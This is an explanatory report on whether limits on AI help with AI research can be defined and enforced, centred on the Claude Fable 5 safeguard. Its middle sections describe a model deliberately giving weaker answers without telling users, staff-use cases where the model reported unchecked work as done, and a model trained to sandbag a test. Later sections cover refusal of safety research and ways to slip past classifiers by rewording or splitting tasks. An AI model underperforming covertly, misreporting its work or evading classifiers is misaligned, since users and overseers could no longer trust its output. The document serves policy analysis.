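# Can Restrictions on AI Help with AI Research Be Defined and Enforced?

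## What it means to restrict AI help with AI research

A restriction on AI help with AI research limits the assistance an AI model may give to people who build or alter other AI models. A developer can build the limit into its own model or write it into a contract, and a government can impose it by law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built such a limit into Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). The usual worry is that people will use the help to produce a powerful model with weaker safeguards (measures that limit what a deployed model will do, such as trained refusal or a check on who holds an account). Ordinary machine learning needs the same code, mathematics and hardware skills as the restricted work, so people disagree about whether anyone can state such a limit clearly or apply it without blocking legitimate work.

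Suppose an engineer is training a language model on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The code runs without an error message, but the model comes out slightly worse than it does on a single GPU. The engineer pastes the code into an AI assistant and asks what is wrong. The code is missing a line that runs an operation called an all-reduce. When several GPUs share a calculation, each ends up with part of a sum, and the all-reduce adds the parts and gives every GPU the total. Without it, each GPU carries on with its own partial sum.

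Faults like this turn up in well-known software. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reproduced 11 such "silent bugs" from the public issue pages of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models, and a companion library. They also found three new ones. One of the bugs took 4,000 training steps, or more than six hours, to cause a 3 percent difference in the error curve that engineers usually watch.

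Very different people could send the request. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They used up to 4,096 GPUs and a modified copy of Megatron-LM. Microsoft, Amazon and ByteDance also use or adapt Megatron-LM, according to Jiang and colleagues. So a doctoral student in Lausanne and an engineer at a rival AI company can hit the same fault in the same file and send identical text.

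The size of the project may not be clear from the request either. The method in *TTrace* tests a smaller version of the model against a copy that runs on one GPU, and the paper's experiments ran on a single machine with eight GPUs. Someone preparing a run on ten thousand GPUs therefore has good reason to ask about eight. The answer may also be just a small code change. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) examined 308 bugs in three such frameworks and found that minimal code changes can resolve 48% of them.

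### How developers make a large model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole process and describes six language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

Developers begin by collecting and filtering text. They increasingly add text written by other models, then convert everything into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model takes in. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

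Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts its parameters to improve the prediction. Because a full run is expensive, developers make its main design choices by testing small models first. The K2 Team had planned to process 67 million tokens between parameter updates when training its flagship model, but halved that figure after tests on models between a twelfth and an eighth as wide. Seen on their own, these tests would be hard to tell from a student project, even though they determined a setting for a very large run.

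The later stages of training are less clearly separated. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised data. The K2 Team kept the same next-token objective in this phase and trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. The team trained separate copies of its flagship model in five domains by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training favours what succeeded. It then merged the copies into one model. Developers also usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training. Evaluation, meaning tests of ability and safety, takes place throughout training.

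The next level down is the hardware and the low-level code that runs it. A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so engineers split it. The K2 Team split individual layers across groups of eight GPUs and spread the training data across the groups. Because machines fail and training can go wrong, the team rolled its flagship model back to an earlier saved copy 40 times during pretraining. The Swiss engineers wrote their own GPU program for one mathematical function in Apertus because the existing version would not run with some of their software. They then made their program about 20 percent faster. Further upstream, chip companies design the processors.

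Ordinary machine learning shares most of these steps. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a model of compiled computer programs. The team tokenised 202 million program functions, pretrained the model from scratch and spread the run over 256 GPUs. This work fits any literal definition of a pretraining pipeline on distributed training infrastructure. But the model had 350 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the K2 flagship, and it learned to fill in hidden tokens in program code, so it does not compete with frontier chatbots.

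Small companies do related work. The developer Jonathon Ready runs a travel site with a reranker (a model that reorders search results) and an embedding model (one that turns text into numbers for comparison) that Ready trained. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) objects that Anthropic gave examples of frontier development without a clear line. Ready points out that the image-and-text model CLIP was frontier research five years ago, and a one-person startup now adapts it.

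The largest projects differ from others mostly in scale. The main Apertus run took about three months and over six million GPU hours. For the successor model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a reservation that grew from about 150 nodes to 600, or 2,400 GPUs at four per node. But a single question about one step seldom reveals the scale of the whole project. Scale also does not separate universities from companies, as these two Swiss runs show.

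### Three things a restriction may aim at

Discussions of restricted AI research often run together three aims that call for different rules.

One purpose of a restriction is to avoid helping others train powerful new models. The harm is that more developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", as Anthropic puts it. The relevant help is engineering help with the stages above, especially the expensive ones. This worry is related to a more familiar one, that AI will automate AI research. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and six of them list AI research or self-improvement among the threats they cover. Those policies, though, mainly concern what a company's own model has become able to do, while a restriction on help concerns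 who else benefits.

Another aim is to avoid helping people weaken the safeguards of an existing model. The harm is direct misuse, since the model already has the capability and only its refusals prevent harmful use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can rapidly undo safety training. A rule about pretraining pipelines would not cover this further training, which involves no pretraining.

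The remaining aim is to stop people copying a model through its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The copier gains capability without repeating the research behind it, the copy may lack the original's refusals, and the original developer loses business. The individual requests may have nothing to do with AI. A copier might ask for ten thousand solutions to school chemistry problems, and only the volume and pattern of the requests would reveal the purpose. Anthropic accordingly lists distillation attempts separately from frontier development. The technique itself is ordinary. The K2 Team used a form of it to finish its smallest model, with several of its own models as teachers.

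All three can lead to a less restricted model, meaning one with weaker safeguards than the model that gave the help. They differ in how much computing power the restricted party needs and in the evidence an enforcer would have to look for.

### Five ways to draw the line

A restriction on AI help with AI research is a second-order control, meaning that it limits the tools, know-how and assistance used to produce something dangerous, while other rules cover the dangerous thing itself. The classic precedent is export controls on machine tools, which can shape both weapon parts and car parts. Such means are nearly always dual-use, with both legitimate and dangerous applications, so the rule-maker must decide how to distinguish the dangerous cases. There are five main options, and whether the request about the missing all-reduce is restricted depends on which one the rule-maker chooses.

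A rule can list the tasks or items it restricts. Anthropic, for example, names pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Read literally, such a list covers the request no matter who sends it, and also covers the Lincoln Laboratory project. Lists are easy to read but become outdated, as Ready's example of CLIP suggests.

A technical threshold replaces the name with a number, such as the count of GPUs or parameters, and its effect depends on what is counted. One K2-Horizon model has about 37 billion parameters but uses fewer than 5 billion for any given token, and it performs nearly as well as a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters for every token. A limit of 10 billion would cover both models if it counted total parameters, but only the second if it counted parameters in use. The only number in the opening request is eight GPUs, which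 is no guide to the run the engineer is preparing.

A requester's purpose seems closer to what people care about. The Swiss group wants an open multilingual model for research, and the company wants to overtake a competitor. But the text of the request doesn't include either purpose, and a requester who expects to be asked can claim whatever purpose would be allowed.

A rule can instead depend on the person. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which approved applicants can get adjusted safeguards. Under a similar scheme, the university could get its bug fixed and the company could not, unless its engineers used a university account. Export lawyers call rules about purpose end-use controls and rules about the person end-user controls.

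Finally, a rule can depend on the resulting product, including how capable the new model is, what safeguards it has, and whether it competes with the model that helped. Such a rule makes it harder to separate harmless universities from dangerous rivals. The K2 flagship came from a university, and *K2-Horizon* places it first or second on most coding and agentic tests against four openly available models of about the same date. A product rule might well restrict that university. It is also hard to apply when help is requested, months before there is any product to inspect.

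### Tests for a rule and for its enforcement

The cases that follow put the same questions to every rule. A rule is coherent if it passes three tests.

- Two informed people would apply it alike. A ban on help with "pretraining" fails to the extent that one engineer counts midtraining and another does not.
- What it covers tracks the harm, so that it catches most of the dangerous work and little else.
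- The enforcer can observe what the rule depends on. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated monitoring can draw on requests, answers, conversation history and a user's past activity. None of these shows the size of a computing cluster unless the user mentions it.

These tests conflict. A rule against helping anyone who will release a powerful model without adequate safeguards would match the harm almost exactly, but an enforcer could hardly ever tell when it applied. An enforcer could easily detect code that contains an all-reduce and uniformly apply a ban on helping with it, but most of what the ban blocked would be harmless.

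A coherent rule can still work badly when enforced. AI companies often enforce restrictions with a classifier, a separate automated system that flags requests or answers in a restricted category. It can miss restricted requests or flag permitted ones (false positives). Developers can reduce one kind of error by making the classifier more or less sensitive, but this increases the other. Because restricted work is rare, most flags can be mistakes even if the classifier seldom flags permitted requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is restricted, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 restricted ones and 999 permitted ones, so more than nine in ten flags are mistakes. Users can also adapt to avoid detection. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they can get past some classifiers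 by splitting a task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

A developer can reduce the harm from false positives with a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user with the broken training code still gets an answer, perhaps a good one, but the loss can still be severe for demanding work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for their research because it hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model. Fallback also makes the restriction less effective, since a rival who triggers it loses only the difference in capability between the two models.

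The last measure of enforcement is how much help restricted parties can get anyway, which export-control specialists call foreign availability when the other supplier is outside the control. For the all-reduce bug, they can get a great deal. Megatron-LM is public, the K2 Team has released its training framework, data pipelines and logs, and in the test that Jiang and colleagues timed, their tool found a bug in 54 seconds without an AI assistant. Refusing this request would probably delay a well-staffed rival by a few hours. A refusal could cause a much longer delay where the know-how is scarce and unpublished, and the strength of the case for refusing then depends on how much better the restricted model is than the help a rival could get elsewhere.

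## Claude Fable 5 and the block on frontier model development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the first publicly available model in the company's Mythos class, a tier above its Opus models. Anthropic had at first withheld such models because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Goldman recalls in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When one flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively and said they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions.

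The launch announcement left out a fourth category, "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic described it only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the document in which it reports its safety tests. Fable 5 would answer flagged requests in this category itself instead of handing them to another model, but it would answer less well than it could, and the user would not be told. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, preserves the original passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

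### The hidden limits and their withdrawal

Anthropic named three ways of weakening an answer. Prompt modification changes or adds to the text of a request before the model processes it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra parameters, so a developer can run a slightly altered model for some requests without retraining all of it.

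It is hard to weaken a model in one area without affecting its other abilities. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress.

Critics found the passage within hours, and Ready was among those who publicised it. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who until recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, calling it "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic apologised late on Wednesday 10 June and announced that flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. On 11 June it rewrote the passage in the system card. Anthropic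 announced the end of the hidden version less than two days after the launch, though some articles from late 2026 still describe it as current policy.

On the website and in the apps, Opus now takes over automatically, and users see a notice naming it. Software that calls the model through the API, the interface for developers, gets a refusal with a reason unless its developer has opted in to fallback. In the rewritten passage, Anthropic has replaced the 0.03 percent estimate with a statement that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research".

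### Four wordings of the restricted category

Anthropic has described its concerns, or what it blocks, in at least four documents. The earliest is its Risk Report of February 2026, which it published four months before Fable 5 and later cited as the reason for the safeguard. The system card came next. The other two are *Refusals and fallback*, a page of API documentation, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for ordinary users, both in their autumn 2026 versions.

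| Document | Wording | What the wording depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, February 2026 (Anthropic) | Other developers building powerful systems with similar risks, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards" | The safety of the resulting model |
| System card, June 2026 (Anthropic) | Frontier LLM development, for example pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or the design of machine-learning chips | The task |
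| API documentation, autumn 2026 (Anthropic) | Requests that could help develop "competing AI models" | Competition with Anthropic |
| Help page, autumn 2026 (Anthropic) | A narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design and kernels for "certain non-standard chips" | The task, and partly the hardware |

These wordings don't cover the same people. A rival company with stricter safeguards than Anthropic's is building a competing model and doing the listed tasks, but it is not the kind of developer that the Risk Report identifies as a concern. A start-up that designs AI chips and trains no models is covered by both task lists but has no competing model, and whether it adds to the risk depends on who buys the chips.

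The task lists would miss someone who trains an open model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, although the resulting less restricted model ought to cause concern. The competition wording in the API terms may miss this case too, because the model may not compete with anyone. On a broad reading, that wording could cover a small firm that trains a customer-service chatbot on one GPU, though its work is neither frontier development nor especially risky. The task lists clearly cover the Swiss universities behind Apertus, which ran distributed training on thousands of GPUs. It is unclear whether the competition wording does, since a free multilingual research model might or might not take customers from Claude.

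Of the three criteria, the task is the easiest for a classifier to identify from a request. So the enforced rule is probably closest to the task wording, and the other two criteria explain why Anthropic wants the rule. It would then be fairly easy to observe whether a request falls under the rule, but the rule is only loosely related to the harm.

Even the task wording is less clear than it looks. The autumn list no longer includes pretraining pipelines. This may be a real narrowing or just a different choice of examples, because both lists open with words like "such as". A researcher who wants help filtering pretraining text therefore can't tell whether the restriction still applies. The new item, on kernels for "non-standard" chips, is also unclear. A kernel is a small low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip, like the function that the Swiss engineers rewrote for Apertus.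 Most kernel work is for NVIDIA's GPUs, so informed engineers could easily disagree about whether "non-standard" covers chips made in China, the in-house processors of large American companies, or a start-up's prototype.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic also clarified that it mainly had in mind foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are nearly useless. If so, the purpose is closest to an end-user control, a rule about who gets the help, though none of the four wordings refers to nationality or ownership. Anthropic presumably restricted tasks rather than users because a determined foreign laboratory would not sign up under its own name, but the rule therefore also covers every domestic team doing the same tasks.

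The June safeguard is less closely connected to the Risk Report than the system card suggests. In February Anthropic listed three ways its work might speed up other developers: they could distil its models, learn from leaks or from studying what its models do, or benefit from the investment and chip supply that its success attracts. The list did not include direct engineering help, which the safeguard restricts. Anthropic also did not claim to know that speeding up AI is bad overall. It noted that faster progress leaves less time to study moderately capable systems and to adapt laws, but might preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. That last consideration fits a restriction aimed at foreign adversaries fairly well, but it does not support one that also slows a university in Lausanne.

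### Was the model good enough at AI research to need a limit?

In the original passage, Anthropic justified the safeguard by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Elsewhere in the same card, it concluded that the model underlying Fable 5 remained "well below" the company's human engineers at AI research and development. These statements seem at first to conflict, and Mowshowitz thought there was a tension or that something was missing.

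Much of the tension comes from conflating separate thresholds, and the one the model failed to reach is very high. Under its safety policy, Anthropic would have had to find either that the model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI was dramatically speeding up progress, which it judges by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. The evidence that the model fell short was mostly practical. Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its staff. In 41, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case, it declared a production release healthy after looking for only one kind of error. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting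 several weeks.

A model can fall well short of this and still be a great help to a rival. On a test of writing faster kernels, the model achieved a speed-up of about 431 times, and Anthropic equates a speed-up of 300 times with 40 hours of human effort. It passed the top human thresholds on all of the company's automated research tasks except writing a compiler, where it passed 85 percent of the complex tests against a threshold of 90 percent. Anthropic adds that AI assistance speeds up its own staff mainly in carrying out engineering work, and much less in research judgment. Writing kernels and building training infrastructure are engineering work, so the restriction targets the part of AI research where the model was already strong.

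The card describes the model as too weak to count as an automated researcher but strong enough to need limiting. It doesn't give a number or test for how much help is too much. Without one, Anthropic could extend the restriction to weaker models, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it was applying the same standard.

The card allows a rough estimate of what a flagged user loses. In one test, a model has to make a small language model train faster. When Anthropic repeated this test in June 2026 on a single type of processor, with about 30 trials per model, the average speed-up was 69.6 times for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the added safeguards, and 32.6 times for Opus 4.8. A fourfold speed-up corresponds to four to eight hours of human work. A rival who hits the safeguard therefore gets roughly half the benefit on this task, which is still a large speed-up. Opus 4.8 also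 tended to stop after one round of follow-up improvements, so an engineer who told it to continue might close some of the gap. The test uses a tiny model, so it is weak evidence about a run on ten thousand GPUs, where the difference could be larger.

Evidence since June has slightly strengthened the case for the restriction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises an August Risk Report, in which the company reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems and that the company's AI research had become significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In September Anthropic still placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, well below its human researchers and engineers. An outside assessment, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately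 support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This finding doesn't show that the risk was high, but it makes a cautious policy easier to defend.

### The case for hiding the limit

Anthropic didn't explain why it had hidden the safeguard until it decided to make it visible, in a statement from its developer account that Mowshowitz reproduces. The company argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

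A hidden safeguard can be narrower than a visible one because it doesn't show users which requests it catches. With a visible fallback, someone who wants restricted help can reword a question until the notice stops appearing, and software can do this thousands of times. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that evolves prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. The method can find wordings that defeat Anthropic's classifiers quite generally. To withstand it, a developer has to flag both the restricted requests and the similar, mostly harmless requests that could disguise them. If the answer instead gets somewhat worse without notice, the attacker has no clear signal to work from, and the developer can leave the similar requests alone.

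Users of Fable 5 were soon trading tips of this kind. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, who reported success by mentioning safety every six words and never using the word "improve". The researcher was probably joking, but a visible safeguard encourages people to experiment this way, and a rival can do so as easily as a safety researcher.

It is hard to know how much protection secrecy would have given. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expected a well-funded laboratory to recognise the weakened answers after a few hours of study. Another doubted it, because a laboratory that has never seen the full-strength answers has nothing to compare them with. That doubt seems reasonable for open-ended research advice but is weaker for engineering. A laboratory can time the kernel it gets back, then send the same problem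 disguised as work on weather simulation and compare the results. It can also check whether Fable 5 does any better than Opus 4.8. Secrecy would therefore probably have slowed a capable rival's probing without stopping it.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if hidden limits are more robust, Anthropic didn't use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more urgent. Anthropic's statement doesn't address this. One possible reason is that the visible safeguards triggered in up to 5 percent of sessions, and silently giving worse answers that often would have made the product unreliable for many ordinary customers.

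### The replies to it

The most common objection was about trust. A user who gets a bad answer about training code can't tell whether the question was hard, the model made a mistake, or Anthropic weakened the answer. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert objected less to the cybersecurity and biology filters, which were frustrating but visible to users, and asked why Anthropic hadn't built a visible classifier for AI research too.

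Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's reasons for restricting rivals but still thought the hidden version of the limit unacceptable. The limit might affect only 0.03 percent of requests, but if users worry about it in 3 percent, the damage is a hundred times more widespread. By this reasoning, a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 would do less harm even if it affected 0.3 percent of requests, ten times as many, because those users would still get an answer from Opus 4.8 and everybody else could stop wondering. This seems right as long as the fallback model is good, but it would be less convincing if the alternative were a flat refusal.

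In the system card, Anthropic also assesses the risk that its model might undermine research at other AI developers of its own accord, and rates this unlikely. Yet under the hidden safeguard, Anthropic itself would have made the model covertly give such developers worse work. A defender could answer that holding back effort is different from planting errors, and Anthropic did promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully", but a customer would have had no way to confirm that the model was only holding back.

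The second objection was that hidden limits prevent users from reporting errors. Users complain about wrong flags when they can see them, and developers use the complaints to correct the classifier. Understanding AI reports that on the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade under the biology safeguard, and that the model answered it normally shortly afterwards. Under a hidden limit, nobody would have known to complain. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic could have widened the category over time, and outsiders would have noticed at most that the model seemed a bit worse. The same essay reports that safety researchers were reluctant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the limit.

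Making the safeguard visible largely answers both of these objections, but not the third, which is that one company decides who may use the best available tool to build competing models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares this to pulling up a ladder, because if the model does speed up AI development, withholding it makes it harder for universities, open-source developers and rival companies to catch up. Lambert suspected that "market entrenchment" was a motive behind the language of safety. Ball, quoted by Goldman, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been hype to excuse monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that concentrating such capabilities would slow science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic kept for itself the use it denied to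 others.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible version but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argued that a company may reasonably refuse to let others use its best product to build competing ones, whether for safety or business reasons, and that Anthropic probably had both motives. Mowshowitz also argued that the restricted model should be compared with having only Opus, since Anthropic needed some safeguards before it could release the model.

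That last argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for AI research. Anthropic had held Mythos models back because of their hacking ability, but nothing in its public account suggests that it would have held back Fable 5 for being able to help with pretraining. The wording of the API documentation gives some support to the critics' view of Anthropic's motive. Developers who trigger the safeguard read about competing models and commercial terms, but not about the worry over safeguards elsewhere. Anthropic could have both commercial and safety motives. Either would give it reason to restrict a rival that is careless about safety. The two motives lead to different policies only for careful competitors, which the current rule also restricts.

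### How many of the flags are mistakes?

A visible limit is easier to get around, so when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it admitted that keeping it robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives" until the classifiers improved. It gave no figure for the increase, but even a small one could matter because restricted requests are so rare.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests, 100 are truly restricted, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.021 percent of the other 999,900, or about 210 requests. It therefore flags 300 requests in total, or 0.03 percent of traffic, the same share that Anthropic estimated for the hidden version. Only 90 of those 300 flags are correct, so the classifier's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is 30 percent.

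If the false-positive rate rises to 0.1 percent, the classifier produces about 1,000 wrong flags alongside the same 90 correct ones, and its precision falls to 8 percent. If it flagged 0.3 percent of all traffic, the level Mowshowitz was prepared to accept, its precision would be 3 percent.

Catching all 100 restricted requests would raise precision only from 30 to 32 percent in the first case and from 8 to 9 percent in the second. Precision depends far more on how common restricted requests are. If there were 300 in the million and the classifier flagged exactly those, it would still flag 0.03 percent of traffic, but with no mistakes. Anthropic's original estimate covers only the share of traffic affected, and it is compatible with almost any level of precision.

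An average over all traffic also does not show where the errors fall. A classifier for distributed training will not flag requests for recipes. If requests about machine-learning infrastructure made up 1 percent of traffic in the illustration, and all 1,000 wrong flags fell among those 10,000 requests, people doing this work would have one harmless request in ten flagged. Anthropic's estimate that the hidden limit would affect under 0.1 percent of organisations also suggests that the effects would be concentrated.

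One flag can also affect more than one answer. After a fallback in the apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and a retry may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. For API customers who have turned fallback on, Anthropic sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. According to Anthropic's help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory. A user can therefore trigger a flag without typing anything about AI development, for example by asking for a small change in a folder that contains training code.

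### Billing, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic charges for some refused requests. When a classifier stops a request before the model produces any output, the customer pays if the category is biology, frontier LLM development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity refusals at that stage are free. Customers who use fallback pay for both the refused request and the substitute answer, less a credit that covers one technical cost of switching. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it bills the categories in which it measures "low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026".

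The charge for refused requests is unlikely to deter a laboratory with a large budget. At launch, input to Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens, according to Interconnects. At that price, a 400-token probe would cost less than half a cent, and 100,000 probes would cost about $400. Limits on how fast an account can send requests, and the chance that Anthropic notices the pattern, are probably bigger obstacles. But someone who sends 200,000 tokens of code with an innocent question would pay $2 for each refusal.

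The September statement is the only later evidence from Anthropic about errors in this category. It describes a low volume of false positives, meaning few wrong flags in total, which is easy to achieve in a category that seldom triggers. Most flags could still be wrong, as in the first illustration, where only 210 of a million requests were wrongly flagged but they made up 70 percent of all flags. Anthropic's help page describes the billed categories as those where its false-positive rates are "lowest". This compares them with its other categories, including cybersecurity, where it tells users to expect high fallback rates. The lowest of these rates may still not be low for people who train models. Both pages are consistent with improvement since June, but neither includes a number that would show it.

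Outsiders can check more than they could under the hidden version. An API response includes the category of a refusal and the model that finally answered, so a company can count how often its own work triggers the safeguard. Researchers could do the same with a public set of harmless machine-learning tasks. Anthropic has published one such result, but it combines all its safeguards and has no breakdown by category. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of ordinary command-line work, a safety refusal moved Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of trials, and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for the unrestricted Mythos 5. These were standard benchmark tasks, so most of the flags were probably false positives in the ordinary sense, and performance fell only modestly because the fallback model was good. Cybersecurity may account for most of the flags.

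In a similar case from this category, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* lost access to Fable 5 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 took over and did the work well enough that the commenter wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. One anecdote can't establish an error rate, but it suggests how people affected by a hidden limit could have failed to notice it.

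Customers can count flags on harmless work but can't see how many restricted requests get through, because rivals who get restricted help don't report it. They also can't calculate the whole system's precision, because that requires a sample of all customers' flagged requests, which only Anthropic has. Users can't confirm from the responses they see that Anthropic isn't also secretly weakening answers. For that, the public has to rely on Anthropic's word and on the considerable embarrassment the company would face if an employee or a careful tester showed otherwise.

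Legitimate users also have no obvious way to get an exemption. Anthropic plans to open access for some cyberdefence and biology research and invites people to sign up for updates. The help page offers machine-learning researchers a feedback form.

### Which models the block covers

The restriction also applies to Claude Opus 5.5, a later and cheaper model than Fable 5. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its normal safeguards on, the older Opus 5 completed the frontier LLM development tasks that the safeguards intercepted. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5, lists the same category among those Anthropic bills. The block now extends below the Mythos class, for which Anthropic first introduced it.

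It is less clear whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has these classifiers. In late November the API documentation named Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 among the models that have them but did not yet mention Fable 5.2, and the help page covers only Fable 5 and 5.1. The documentation was most likely out of date, because otherwise Anthropic would have lifted the restriction from its most capable public model while keeping it on a weaker one.

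## AI safety research that resembles restricted work

Safety researchers train, alter and test language models, so a rule against helping with model development can easily cover their work too. Safety research shares code with the restricted work, and some of it also needs a less restricted model to work on, which is what such a rule is meant to prevent.

### Why safety researchers need unsafe models

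Anthropic tests both its finished models and helpful-only versions, which lack the safeguards. If a finished model refuses a tester's request to run a covert influence campaign, the tester learns that the refusal worked this time, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. In July 2026, the finished Claude Opus 5 refused to run such campaigns. The helpful-only version was still well below the ability needed to run one on its own, so the two results together are more reassuring than the refusals alone.

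In the September result for Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. But testing only the finished model might have produced mostly refusals and no warning. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training.

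Any other developer who wants to run this kind of test has to make a helpful-only version of its own model. A rule against helping to produce less restricted models would forbid making that version. The work could be allowed under a rule about purpose, but only if the enforcer could tell whether the developer plans to keep the model private or publish it.

Researchers also train models with deliberate flaws, which they call model organisms by analogy with laboratory animals. They need a model they know has a flaw to test whether a method can detect or repair it. *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* describes a 2024 experiment in which a team trained a model to underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities. The model's score fell to 36.1 percent of its normal performance, and safety training then brought it back to 95.6 percent. Out of context, though, a request to help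 train a model that hides its abilities sounds alarming.

A third kind of research looks at how refusals work inside a model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) investigates which parts of a language model encode refusal behaviour. A grant for making safety training less brittle helped pay for the work, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen refusals or weaken them. Its acknowledgments list Claude Code, ChatGPT and Gemini as aids for coding and editing, so restricting AI assistance could directly affect this kind of research.

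### The UK study of refusals

A model can also refuse such work on its own judgment, without any classifier. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came across this while testing whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute first shared results in November 2025.

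The researchers imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as it might run inside the company. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the output of each command the tested model ran. The copy playing the user could also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, for example after a refusal.

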